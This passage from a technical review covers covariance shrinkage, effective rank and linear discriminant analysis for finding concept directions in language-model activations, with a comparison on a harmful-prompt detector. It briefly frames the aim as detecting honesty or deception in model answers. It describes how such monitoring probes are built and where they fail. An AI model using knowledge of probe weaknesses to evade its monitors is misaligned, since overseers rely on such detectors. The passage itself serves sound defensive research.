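Activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Researchers often describe this with a power law, in which the k-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is proportional to k^−α. *Spectral Lens* (2026) fits α to the activation covariances of language models. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) does so for feed-forward layers, the parts of a model that process each position separately, and treats an α of about 1.1 to 1.3 as intermediate concentration. One explanation is that token frequencies also follow a power law. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) uses this to derive a power law for the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, though later layers may change the spectrum.

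If the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^−α, with α = 1.2 and 4,096 coordinates, the largest eigenvalue is about 22,000 times the smallest, and the first 100 directions account for 78% of the variance. This makes the leading directions easier to estimate than when the true covariance is the identity. By a rough calculation, 100 examples are enough to distinguish the first dozen or two from sampling noise. But the estimated variance is still zero in about 4,000 dimensions, where the true variance is small but positive.

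Effective rank summarises a spectrum in one number. It is exp(−∑pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the eigenvalue λᵢ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, as in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026). It equals d if all d eigenvalues are equal and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. The participation ratio, (∑λᵢ)²/∑λᵢ², has the same extremes, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that effective rank is more sensitive to the long tail of small eigenvalues. For the power law above, effective rank is about 112 and the participation ratio is about 16.

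Published values of effective rank are easy to misread because the definitions differ. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses singular values in the formula where others use eigenvalues. For centred activations, singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so the same power law would have an effective rank of about 2,600 under this definition. Papers also apply the formula to different matrices. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports an effective rank of 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, but this counts the directions in which a small change at the first layer still affects the last one, not the directions in which the activations vary. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* measures covariance between positions in a prompt.

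*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* subtracts the mean before computing the spectrum, because the direction of the mean would otherwise dominate it. In activations, the mean is the component common to all inputs.

A low effective rank can also come from a single coordinate. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews earlier findings that a few outlier coordinates dominate the variance of transformer activations. In the earlier example, the coordinate that ruined the classifier had a variance of 10,000 and the other 4,095 had a variance of 1. The participation ratio of that spectrum is 2 and its effective rank is about 20, although thousands of directions are equally active. An outlier this large is also the easiest direction to find, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.998 with only 100 examples. A small sample can therefore correct the worst failure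 of the mean difference even though it cannot estimate most of Σ.

Because the noise differs between directions, comparing eigenvalues with the Marchenko–Pastur edge can mislead. Bandeira and colleagues describe a permutation method that shuffles each coordinate's values independently across the examples, which preserves the variances but removes the correlations. The method recomputes the eigenvalues after each of many shuffles and keeps only the directions whose original eigenvalues exceed the largest shuffled ones. An outlier coordinate keeps its variance when shuffled, so it raises the threshold for all the others unless one rescales the coordinates first.

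### Tokens from one text are not independent examples

Each text contains many tokens, so pooling their activations seems an easy way to get more data. *Spectral Lens* estimates its covariances this way, with N equal to the number of token positions. One hundred texts of 200 tokens would provide 20,000 activations, which lowers γ from 41 to 0.2 and normally makes S invertible.

However, tokens in the same text share a topic, a style and a format. The total covariance is the sum of the variation within texts and the variation between them. The 20,000 tokens provide plenty of information about the variation within texts, but the estimate of the variation between texts still depends on 100 text averages, which span at most 99 dimensions. Honesty or deception is usually a property of a whole answer, so the variation between texts is the noise that matters most for detecting it. Pooling tokens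 fills the zero eigenvalues with variation within texts, which hides the shortage of texts. The pooled covariance also averages over token positions, whereas the mean difference may come from one particular position.

*EpiKV* (2026), a study of which stored tokens a language model can discard, counts only independent reasoning traces in its statistics. This leaves an effective sample size of 72 for one configuration on a set of mathematics problems and 11 for one on competition problems. The standard errors of its correlations are 0.12 and 0.30, and it makes no claims about individual layers from the competition problems. Acharya and colleagues resampled tokens in one experiment, but acknowledge that resampling whole sentences or documents would have been a stronger test.

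### Where concept directions lie

Errors in the small eigenvalues matter more when contrastive directions have low variance. Acharya and colleagues found signs that they do in 17 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, SmolLM, OLMoE and JetMoE families. They used pairs of words to compute mean differences at the final layer for 27 concepts, such as verb forms and differences between languages.

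Acharya and colleagues took the variances from the unembedding matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix contains one d-dimensional vector per token, so the covariance of these vectors has eigenvectors in the same space as the activations. They ordered the eigenvectors from largest eigenvalue to smallest and calculated the share of each concept direction's squared length along each eigenvector. They then plotted the cumulative share of squared length against the cumulative share of variance. The curve follows the diagonal if the squared length is distributed in proportion to the variance. Their measure, the Gini deviation, is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, and a negative value means that the direction is weighted towards low-variance eigenvectors.

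The average was −0.282, and the value was negative in all 17 models. A second measure, the spectral centre of mass, is the share of variance covered by the point where the curve reaches half the squared length. It averaged 0.93 for concepts and 0.76 for random directions.

Concept directions must be compared with random directions, which also have negative Gini deviations, between −0.16 and −0.28. A random direction spreads its length evenly over the eigenvectors, but the first few eigenvectors have much more than an equal share of the variance, so the curve falls below the diagonal. Concept directions leaned further towards low variance than matched random ones in 13 of the 17 models, and the average difference across all 17 was 0.082. The exceptions were Mistral 7B, OLMoE and the two Llama 3.2 models. The effect beyond chance is therefore fairly common but much smaller than the headline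 figure.

Subtracting matched pairs might cause the effect by cancelling high-variance components that both members of a pair share. To check this, Acharya and colleagues also used logistic probes and sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into separate features. These methods gave averages between −0.17 and −0.28, all within the range for random directions, so the results are weak evidence without a matched comparison for each model.

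Acharya and colleagues did not test the covariance of the activations, which is the matrix that discriminant analysis inverts. This is a larger gap in the evidence, because a direction can have low variance among vocabulary vectors and high variance among activations. Their work also leaves open whether abstract concepts such as honesty behave like the word-level ones.

If the pattern does hold for activations, the small eigenvalues are the ones that matter most. Write δᵢ for the component of δ along the i-th eigenvector of Σ. For the best linear classifier, the squared distance between the class centres, measured in standard deviations, is

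δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = ∑ δᵢ²/λᵢ.

If two classes differ by 1 along a direction, they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart when the variance is 100 and ten standard deviations apart when it is 0.01. A concept that lies along low-variance directions can therefore be very easy to detect, but only if the classifier weights those directions correctly. Those weights depend on the eigenvalues that are estimated least accurately from a small sample. Common spatial patterns, which compares variances directly, is subject to the same errors.

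Discarding the low-variance directions before fitting a classifier is a common way to avoid the noise. In the power-law example, the first 100 principal components would keep 78% of the variance but could lose nearly all of a concept that lies in the other components. Acharya and colleagues warn of the same problem in analyses based on principal components. Shrinkage instead keeps every direction and raises the zero and near-zero eigenvalues, which limits how much the inverse can magnify the noise.

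## Shrinkage of the covariance estimate

The sample covariance S is right on average, but it varies a great deal from one small sample to the next. A multiple of the identity matrix I, with equal variances and no correlations, has almost no sampling error but is usually wrong about the shape of the cloud. Linear shrinkage takes a weighted average of the two:

Σ̂ = θμI + (1 − θ)S.

Here μ = tr(Σ)/d is the average variance per coordinate, and the weight θ lies between 0 and 1. Σ̂ has the same eigenvectors as S, but each eigenvalue λ becomes θμ + (1 − θ)λ. Zero eigenvalues rise to θμ, so Σ̂ is invertible whenever θ > 0.

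### The optimal weight

The standard way to choose θ comes from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. They measure the size of a matrix A by ‖A‖² = tr(AAᵀ)/d, the sum of its squared entries divided by d. Two quantities then determine the best weight:

a² = ‖Σ − μI‖², the squared bias of the target, and
b² = E‖S − Σ‖², the variance of the sample covariance.

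The error of the weighted average is θ(μI − Σ) + (1 − θ)(S − Σ). Since S equals Σ on average, the cross term vanishes when we square this and take the expectation:

E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖² = θ²a² + (1 − θ)²b².

The derivative with respect to θ is 2θa² − 2(1 − θ)b², which is zero at

θ* = b²/(a² + b²).

At this weight, the expected error is a²b²/(a² + b²), which is (1 − θ*) times the expected error of S. If the optimal weight is 0.3, for example, shrinkage removes 30% of the expected error. The derivation requires finite fourth moments but not normally distributed data.

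Both a² and b² depend on the unknown Σ, but the data contain enough information to estimate them. The expected squared distance between S and the target is a² + b², and we can measure that distance directly. For b², note that S is the average of N matrices rₖrₖᵀ, one for each residual. Their scatter around S shows how precise the average is, just as the spread of ordinary measurements gives the standard error of their mean. The algorithm is as follows:

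1. Subtract from each activation the average of its own class, which gives the residuals r₁, …, r_N.
2. Compute S = (1/N)∑rₖrₖᵀ and m = tr(S)/d.
3. Compute c² = ‖S − mI‖², the estimate of a² + b².
4. Compute b̂² = (1/N²)∑‖rₖrₖᵀ − S‖². If it exceeds c², use c² instead.
5. Set θ̂ = b̂²/c² and Σ̂ = θ̂mI + (1 − θ̂)S.
6. Solve Σ̂v = δ̂ for the direction v.

The weight can be computed without building the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, because steps 2 to 4 need only the dot products between residuals. With 100 examples, the dot products fit in a 100 × 100 table.

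Ledoit and Wolf prove that the estimated weight does as well as the true one in the limit where d and N grow together with a bounded ratio. In their simulations, this limit was already a good approximation with 20 variables and 20 observations. Step 4 assumes that the examples are independent, so the formula shrinks too little when the examples are tokens pooled from the same texts.

### A worked example

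Let Σ have 40 eigenvalues of 100 and 4,056 eigenvalues of 1, and let there be 200 normally distributed examples, 100 per class. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the class means as known when computing S. The average variance μ is 1.97 and a² is 94.8. For normal data,

b² = [tr(Σ)² + tr(Σ²)]/(Nd),

which is 79.7. The optimal weight is therefore 79.7/(94.8 + 79.7) = 0.46.

The table compares the result with the true variance along each group of sample eigenvectors, which a rough random-matrix calculation gives.

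| Eigenvectors of S | Number | Average eigenvalue in S | After linear shrinkage | True variance along them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leading | 40 | 120 | 66 | 81 |
| other non-zero | 160 | 20 | 12 | about 1.2 |
| zero | 3,896 | 0 | 0.9 | about 1.2 |

The floor of 0.9 is close to the true value, which removes the most serious fault of S. But the large eigenvalues fall by almost half and become too small, and the middle group becomes about ten times too large. No single weight can fix all three groups, because linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards the average.

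Suppose the class centres are 8 apart and δ is spread evenly over the eigenvectors of Σ. If we estimate δ from the same 200 examples, the plain mean difference classifies about 64% of new examples correctly, because it picks up a lot of noise from the 40 high-variance directions. Multiplying it by the inverse of the shrunken covariance raises the accuracy to about 90%. With the true covariance, the accuracy would be 99.6%.

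### Non-linear shrinkage

Ledoit and Wolf (2012), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, correct each eigenvalue separately. They keep the sample eigenvectors uᵢ and ask which eigenvalues bring the matrix closest to Σ. The answer is

dᵢ = uᵢᵀΣuᵢ,

the true variance along the estimated eigenvector. In the example, these values are the last column of the table.

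The best value for the leading group is 81, although the true eigenvalues are 100, because the estimated eigenvectors are tilted away from the true ones and also cover some low-variance directions. For this reason, *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) advises against using the true eigenvalues even if they were available. Ledoit and Wolf's earlier paper likewise says statisticians should avoid extreme eigenvalues "because they know that they have the wrong eigenvectors".

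Computing dᵢ directly would require Σ. In the limit of large d and N, however, it approaches

λᵢ/|1 − γ − γλᵢm(λᵢ)|²,

where m is the function in the general Marchenko–Pastur law, evaluated as its argument approaches λᵢ. This function depends only on the limiting distribution of the sample eigenvalues, so it can be estimated from the data. The 2012 method covers only samples with more examples than coordinates. Lolas also treats γ above 1, where all the zero eigenvalues receive one common value.

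According to Ledoit and Wolf, linear shrinkage captures most of the possible gain when γ is large or the true eigenvalues are close together. Non-linear shrinkage helps most when γ is small or the eigenvalues differ widely. In the example, γ is large (20.5) but the eigenvalues differ widely. The expected error is 80 for S, 43 after linear shrinkage and about 33 with the best possible eigenvalues.

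The remaining error of 33 comes from the eigenvectors, so correcting the eigenvalues cannot remove it. About a fifth of the squared length of a typical leading eigenvector lies outside the span of the 40 true high-variance directions. The leading eigenvectors also miss about a fifth of those true directions, mostly where S has zero eigenvalues, and the noise in the missed part remains in the mean difference. As a result, even the best eigenvalues raise accuracy only from about 90% to 91%.

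### Other targets and other estimators

Shrinking towards a scaled identity assumes that variances are roughly equal in the absence of other evidence. Outlier coordinates violate this assumption, as in the earlier case of one coordinate with variance 10,000 and 4,095 with variance 1. With 2,000 examples, the optimal weight is only 0.0015 because the identity fits the outlier so poorly. Shrinkage raises the zero eigenvalues to 0.005, while the other ordinary directions keep an average eigenvalue of about 2. The inverse therefore gives almost no relative weight to the directions with eigenvalues near 2, which hold nearly half of an evenly spread δ. Even if δ were known exactly, the alignment would be about 0.72. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance before shrinking avoids this problem.

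A diagonal target, which keeps the estimated variances and shrinks only the covariances, has a similar effect. It assumes that the coordinate axes are meaningful, because rotating the data would change the result. *A comparison of shrinkage estimators of the cosmological precision matrix* (2024) describes how to estimate the weight for a general target. For a diagonal target, the formula compares the sampling variance of the off-diagonal entries with their squared size. Jiang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, used a diagonal target for activations from Llama 3-8B. They had fewer than ten answers per question, so they assumed that all questions share one covariance and pooled the residuals. Their experiments compare whole steering methods, so the contribution of the shrinkage is unclear.

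The limiting case, setting every covariance to zero, gives the same classifier as the mean difference of rescaled coordinates. It would therefore gain little in the worked example if the 40 large directions were spread over all the coordinates. It works well if coordinates are nearly uncorrelated, or if the sample is too small to estimate their correlations usefully.

Oracle approximating shrinkage keeps the scaled-identity target but assumes normal data, so that b² depends only on tr(Σ) and tr(Σ²). The method starts with a guess for Σ, computes the weight, updates the guess and repeats until the weight converges. The software package *Covariance* attributes it to Chen, Wiesel, Eldar and Hero (2010), along with another refinement of the Ledoit–Wolf formula. That refinement takes the formula's expected value given the sample covariance, and *Precision versus Shrinkage* (2023) describes it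 as suited to normal samples with many variables and few observations. Both methods can reduce the error in the estimated weight, but heavy-tailed activations would violate their assumption of normality.

A ridge estimate adds a constant k to every eigenvalue, giving S + kI. Friedman introduced this kind of regularisation into discriminant analysis in 1989, according to *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2025). Multiplying a covariance matrix by a constant does not change the direction, so ridge with k = θμ/(1 − θ) gives the same direction as linear shrinkage. A fixed ridge therefore differs from Ledoit–Wolf only in how one chooses the amount of shrinkage. In the example, the optimal weight corresponds to k = 1.65.

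Some fixed rules give a very different amount of shrinkage. *DEFTS* (Zeng, 2026) classifies images from a few labelled examples using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. Its covariance estimate has an untuned ridge equal to tr(S) divided by the number of independent residuals. In our example, this rule would give k = 40 and reduce accuracy from 90% to about 78%. However, Zeng applied it after reducing the number of dimensions, which makes the ridge smaller relative to the eigenvalues.

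Truncation can either discard every direction outside the leading components, which assumes that the rest contain no useful signal, or keep those directions and give them all the average of the remaining eigenvalues. In the worked example, the second version would set the eigenvalues outside the 40 leading components to 0.8, close to their true values, but only if someone knew to choose 40.

Zeng truncated the space spanned by the text descriptions of the classes. With few training images, removing 5% of the variance in this space improved accuracy, but removing 50% strongly reduced it. With all the training images, even removing 5% usually lowered accuracy. Truncation thus helped only when the reduction in noise outweighed the loss of signal.

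Chalvidal and colleagues try to correct the eigenvectors as well. They start with a random noise vector X₀ with covariance I and an observed example X. If the two are independent, αX₀ + βX has covariance α²I + β²S, which is linear shrinkage towards the identity when α² + β² = 1. They replace this linear combination with a neural network trained to move noise points gradually towards the data, then compute the covariance of many generated points. Because the movement is non-linear, the eigenvectors can change. Training has to stop early, because a fully trained network with enough capacity would reproduce S and its errors.

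On brain scans with 200 regions and 100 time points for training, the method had an average negative log-likelihood of 31.0 on later time points, compared with 51.7 for Ledoit–Wolf (lower is better). It took about 7 seconds, while Ledoit–Wolf took 10 milliseconds. The Ledoit–Wolf formula does not account for the correlation between neighbouring time points in a scan, so part of the gap may come from a poorly chosen weight. The tests did not include classification or data with close to 4,096 coordinates, so the benefit for a contrastive direction is unknown.

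### The best weight for a direction

Ledoit and Wolf choose the weight that minimises the squared error in the entries of Σ. That error is largest where the variance is largest, but discriminant analysis uses Σ⁻¹, which is largest where the variance is smallest. In the example, the best eigenvalue for a leading eigenvector is 81 for estimating Σ but only about 5 for estimating Σ⁻¹, where the best multiplier is uᵢᵀΣ⁻¹uᵢ ≈ 0.20. Ledoit and Wolf therefore recommend estimating the inverse directly when the inverse is needed.

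Donoho and Ghorbani (2018), in *Optimal Covariance Estimation for Condition Number Loss in the Spiked Model*, use an error measure designed for directions. They compute κ, the largest eigenvalue of Σ⁻¹ᐟ²Σ̂Σ⁻¹ᐟ² divided by the smallest. If Σ̂ is a multiple of Σ, κ is 1. Otherwise, for the least favourable δ, using Σ̂ in place of Σ divides the separation between the classes, in standard deviations, by

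(√κ + 1/√κ)/2.

This assumes that δ is known exactly. In the spiked model, where all but a few eigenvalues are 1, the rule with the best worst-case guarantee replaces every sample eigenvalue below the Marchenko–Pastur edge γ₊ with 1, and every larger eigenvalue λ with 1 + (λ − γ₊)/(1 + γ).

The rule shrinks large eigenvalues severely. Suppose there is a single true eigenvalue of 100 and γ is 20.5, as before. The sample eigenvalue is about 121, and the rule reduces it to about 5. In the worst case, this makes the separation 3.9 times smaller than with the true covariance. Ignoring the covariance would make it 5 times smaller, and using 83, the best value for estimating Σ, would make it 8.7 times smaller. Using 83 does worse because the estimated eigenvector is not exactly aligned with the true one (their cosine is 0.91). Dividing by 83 removes almost everything along the estimated eigenvector,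 including useful signal, but leaves the noise along the part of the true eigenvector perpendicular to the estimate.

Donoho and Ghorbani also find that the optimal correction can ignore a direction that clearly has high variance. With γ = 50, an eigenvalue above 65 is clear evidence of a real high-variance direction, but the optimal correction sets the largest eigenvalue to 1 unless it exceeds 104. Treating all variances as equal can therefore be the best choice when the sample is very small.

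Lolas reaches a different conclusion by averaging over many possible δ, with independent coordinates of equal variance, and by including the error in δ̂. When the signal is strong, the best eigenvalues for classification are approximately those that non-linear shrinkage gives for estimating Σ. When it is weak, other choices can do better. The reason is visible when Σ is known. Lolas's formula for the best estimate of δ then leads to a weight on each eigenvector of

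1/[λ(λ + τ)], with τ = N‖δ‖²/(4d).

If τ is much larger than the variances, this is proportional to the usual 1/λ. If τ is much smaller, it is proportional to 1/λ², because high-variance directions also have the noisiest mean differences. In the running case, with 50 examples per class and centres 8 apart, the signal is weak by this standard, since τ is 0.39 and the variances are 1.

These two results conflict. Noise in the mean difference is a reason to discount high-variance directions more than the inverse covariance does, while tilted eigenvectors and an unfavourable δ are a reason to discount them less. With few examples, the noise in the mean difference is usually too large to ignore, so Lolas's average case seems more relevant unless δ is known to overlap with the high-variance directions. If concepts are concentrated in low-variance directions, neither set of assumptions fits exactly.

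In practice, the difference between sensible rules may be small. Lolas compared several at γ = 0.75, with half of the true eigenvalues small and half equal to 15. The two non-linear corrections, one designed for Σ and one for Σ⁻¹, performed almost identically and slightly better than the best ridge, and the unregularised covariance performed worst. In the worked example, too, accuracy would stay at about 90 or 91% if the weight were reduced from 0.46 towards zero, but it would fall to 78% if the weight were raised to 0.95.

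### Formula or cross-validation

The Ledoit–Wolf formula is a good default when the examples are independent and too few to hold any out, provided the coordinates have been rescaled. It takes milliseconds to compute, so it is also convenient for repeated fits across many layers or random subsets.

Cross-validation can be used to choose the shrinkage weight in cases the formula does not cover. It fits the estimate on part of the data with several candidate weights, scores each on the rest, and repeats this for different splits. *Cross-validated covariance estimators for high-dimensional minimum-variance portfolios* (2019) points out that the same procedure works for any shrinkage target without a new derivation. Cross-validation can also handle dependent examples if each split keeps all tokens from a text, or both members of a matched pair, on the same side.

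The score used to choose the ridge should match the purpose of the estimate. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes choosing a ridge by the likelihood of held-out data, which favours a good fit to the whole covariance. For a detection direction, held-out class separation or classification loss is more relevant. These scores reflect the error in δ̂ as well as in Σ̂, so using them directly addresses the conflict between the random-matrix results.

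With 100 examples in total, a cross-validated accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish similar shrinkage weights. Testing a few widely spaced weights, including the formula's, is enough. If none scores clearly higher than the formula's weight, the formula's weight is the safer choice, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

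## Linear discriminant analysis on activations

With a usable estimate of Σ, we can look for the direction that separates the classes best relative to their spread. After projection onto a direction w, the class centres are wᵀδ apart and the variance within each class is wᵀΣw. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Fisher introduced in 1936, maximises the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Up to a constant factor, this ratio is

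J(w) = (wᵀδ)²/(wᵀΣw).

Doubling w leaves J unchanged, so only its direction matters. At the maximum the gradient is zero, which requires

Σw = [(wᵀΣw)/(wᵀδ)] δ.

The bracket is a single number, so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Substituting this back gives J = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the squared distance between the class centres in standard deviations. If both classes are normally distributed with covariance Σ and the threshold is halfway between the centres, the error rate for any w is

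Φ(−½ wᵀδ/√(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

In an example with two uncorrelated coordinates, the variances are 100 and 1 and the class means differ by δ = (10, 2). The mean difference gives the first coordinate five times the weight of the second, although the classes are only one standard deviation apart on the first and two apart on the second. Along this direction, the class means are 104 apart and the standard deviation is 100, so the classes are 1.04 standard deviations apart and 30% of new examples are misclassified. LDA divides each difference by its variance, which gives the weights (0.1, 2). This increases the separation to √5, or 2.24, standard deviations and reduces the error to 13%.

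LDA is also equivalent to taking the mean difference after whitening. Multiplying every activation by Σ^(−1/2) makes the within-class covariance the identity and turns the mean difference into Σ^(−1/2)δ. Expressing that direction in the original coordinates requires a second factor of Σ^(−1/2), which gives the LDA direction, Σ⁻¹δ.

### How far the two directions can differ

The mean difference and the LDA direction coincide if and only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ. Otherwise, the angle between them depends on the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) prove that the cosine of this angle is at least 1/κ, and use this bound to justify studying the mean difference instead of LDA for steering.

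The bound is loose. Kantorovich's inequality gives a sharper one:

cosine ≥ 2√κ/(1 + κ).

In the two-coordinate example κ is 100, so the first bound is 0.01 and the second is 0.198. The actual cosine is 0.245, an angle of 76 degrees. The second bound, 2√κ/(1 + κ), is also the smallest fraction of LDA's separation that the mean difference can retain. In this example the mean difference retains 47%.

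For the power-law spectrum described earlier, with κ near 22,000, the sharper lower bound on the cosine is only 0.013, so the two directions could be almost at right angles. A ridge brings them closer together by reducing κ. In the example, adding 10 to both variances lowers κ to 10 and guarantees a cosine of at least 0.57. But it also raises the error from 13% to 25%, because the covariance was known exactly and needed no correction.

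### The cost of estimating the covariance

Suppose the true covariance is the identity, so correcting for it has no benefit, and the class centres are 2 apart. The best possible error is then 16%. The separation along any estimated direction is 2 times that direction's alignment with δ.

The mean difference estimated from N examples, half in each class, has an alignment of about 2/√(4 + 4d/N) with δ. Multiplying this estimate by S⁻¹ rotates it further from δ. For normal data, S is independent of the class averages and has no preferred direction, so this rotation is independent of the error in the mean difference. The alignment is therefore multiplied by √(1 − γ), where γ = d/N, the factor given earlier for a known mean difference.

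With 4,096 coordinates and 5,000 examples, the mean difference has an alignment of 0.74 and an error of 23%. Inverting the estimated covariance multiplies the alignment by √(1 − 0.82), or 0.43, which lowers it to 0.32 and raises the error to 38%. LDA thus loses most of the accuracy above chance by correcting for correlations that do not exist.

| Examples in total, with d = 4,096 | Error of the mean difference | Error of LDA with a ridge close to zero |
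|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 28% | 34% |
| 4,200 | 24% | 46% |
| 5,000 | 23% | 38% |
| 8,192 | 21% | 28% |
| 40,960 | 17% | 18% |

The results in the last column are worst when the number of examples is close to the number of coordinates. LDA does better with 2,048 examples than with 4,200, so collecting more data could make the detector worse. Shrinkage removes this drop in performance. For an identity covariance, the optimal Ledoit–Wolf weight is 1, which reduces LDA to the mean difference.

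When there are more examples than coordinates, LDA's errors in the table apply to any covariance that puts the classes 2 standard deviations apart, because a linear change of coordinates does not affect unregularised LDA. Such a change can affect the mean difference, so the comparison depends on how much separation the mean difference loses by ignoring Σ. If the mean difference kept 47% of the separation, as in the two-coordinate example, and δ were known, unregularised LDA would need about 5,200 examples in 4,096 dimensions to do as well.

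### Why a pseudo-inverse can remove the signal

With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix can't be inverted. Adding a tiny ridge and using a pseudo-inverse both solve this, but they have opposite effects on the directions with zero estimated variance. The ridge gives those directions the largest weights. As the ridge shrinks, the LDA direction approaches the part of the mean difference orthogonal to all the residuals, which the pseudo-inverse discards.

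In the running example with centres 8 apart, LDA with a tiny ridge is about 98% accurate, almost the same as the mean difference. LDA with the pseudo-inverse is about 63% accurate.

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) describes KLPCDA, a family of methods in which all differences between classes are lost. The methods combine total, between-class and within-class variation in seven ways, and they replace the d × d matrices with matrices that have one row and one column per example. In these coordinates, a difference between classes is a list of numbers that is constant within each class, while variation within classes is a list that sums to zero in each class. The dot product of a list of the first kind and a list of the second is always zero, so a pseudo-inverse of the within-class matrix removes everything that distinguishes the classes.

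A second problem arises when each class has the same number of examples, as is usual in few-example tests. With L classes, the within-class matrix is then 1/L times a projection, so every eigenvalue is 0 or 1/L. Qu confirmed this on text vectors from Banking77, a collection of customer questions in 77 categories. Five examples per category gave 77 eigenvalues of 0 and 308 of 1/77.

Two of the seven methods then select the best directions from exact ties, and a third selects them from a matrix of zeros, so rounding errors determine the results. Running the same calculation on 16, 8 or 1 processor threads changed the accuracy of the tied methods by up to 12 percentage points and the accuracy of the third by up to 57. Classes of different sizes would break some of the ties but would not restore the lost signal. Qu found the same structure in activations from a language model, as expected, because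 the method and the sampling produce it.

Replacing the pseudo-inverse with a ridge chosen by cross-validation on the labelled examples removed the dependence on threads. The repaired method beat the best of the seven original methods in 45 of 48 test settings.

### Shrinkage LDA with two to ten examples per class

Qu then tested whether correcting for covariance helps at all with so few examples, using four text collections with 4 to 150 classes and three models that turn a text into a single vector. MiniLM and BGE-large are encoders that process text in both directions, and their vectors have 384 and 1,024 coordinates. E5-Mistral comes from a language model that processes text from left to right, and its vectors have 4,096 coordinates. For each collection and model, Qu drew 2, 3, 5 or 10 examples per class, repeated each draw ten times and scored the methods on the full test set.

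Shrinkage LDA estimated the covariance from the pooled residuals of all classes, using the Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage weight. It was compared with a logistic regression probe, whose penalty was chosen by cross-validation, and with nearest centroid, which assigns a text to the class whose mean activation is closest. With two classes, nearest centroid is equivalent to projecting onto the difference between the class means and placing the threshold halfway between them.

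On E5-Mistral, shrinkage LDA won all 16 settings against both rivals, by an average of 3.1 percentage points over the probe and 7.1 over nearest centroid. On BGE-large it lost to nearest centroid in all 16. It matched or beat nearest centroid in only 4 of the 16 MiniLM settings. The results for Banking77 with five examples per class are typical of this contrast:

| Method | MiniLM | BGE-large | E5-Mistral | E5-Mistral reduced to 1,024 coordinates |
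|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 76.8% | 84.6% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Logistic probe | 79.7% | 85.4% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 77.1% | 82.1% | 76.0% | 75.4% |

The last column is evidence against dimension as the explanation. Qu noticed the pattern in an earlier comparison, then set the criteria for further tests before running them. Even with E5-Mistral cut to 1,024 coordinates to match BGE-large, shrinkage LDA's advantage over nearest centroid was larger on E5-Mistral in all eight comparisons. The likely cause is the shape of the within-class covariance, though Qu did not measure it. E5-Mistral is the only model of its kind in the study, so the result may not carry over to other language models.

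The losses on BGE-large show that LDA does not always improve results, even with shrinkage. The Ledoit–Wolf weight is optimal for estimating Σ but may be wrong for estimating the direction. When a class has only two examples, their residuals are negatives of each other and contribute identical terms to S. The Ledoit–Wolf formula treats these terms as independent, which halves its estimate of the noise and makes it shrink too little. This matters much less with 50 examples per class, and it cannot fully explain the losses, because LDA also lost on BGE-large with ten examples per class.

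### An ablation on harmful prompts

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) applies LDA directly to language-model activations. Its detector of harmful prompts, HERALD, uses a separate LDA direction for each layer, computed from activations at the last token of each prompt. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto these directions gives one number per layer. A small neural network then classifies the prompt using seven statistics that summarize how these numbers change with depth.

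Mohammad and Bayazıt changed only the detector's estimate of the direction. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.

| Direction | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo2 7B | With 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 | – |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 | – |
| LDA, no regularisation | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
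| LDA, variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| LDA, fixed ridge | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| LDA, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

Regularisation raises LDA's score on Llama from 61.3 to 86.3. But regularised LDA beats the mean difference, which needs no covariance matrix, by only 0.5 points on Llama and 0.8 on the other two models. Correcting for the variances alone does slightly worse than no correction. These scores are for the whole detector, which reaches 77 even with random directions, so they understate differences between the directions themselves.

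With 100 examples, the fixed ridge scores 81.7 and Ledoit–Wolf 79.6 in Mohammad and Bayazıt's results. This contradicts their claim that the fixed ridge underperforms and Ledoit–Wolf is particularly helpful in this setting. Ledoit–Wolf beats only the variance-only and unregularised versions at that size. One comparison does not establish that a fixed ridge is better in general, especially because the right constant depends on the scale of the activations.

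The cause of the very low unregularised scores is also unclear. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute them to having far fewer training examples than coordinates, but they report results both for 10,000 examples and for a full training set of unstated size. With more than 10,000 examples, γ would be below 0.41, and by the calculation above, LDA should keep at least three quarters of its separation. Scores below that of a random direction would then need another explanation, such as rounding errors in nearly constant directions. Alternatively, the ablation may have used a smaller training set.

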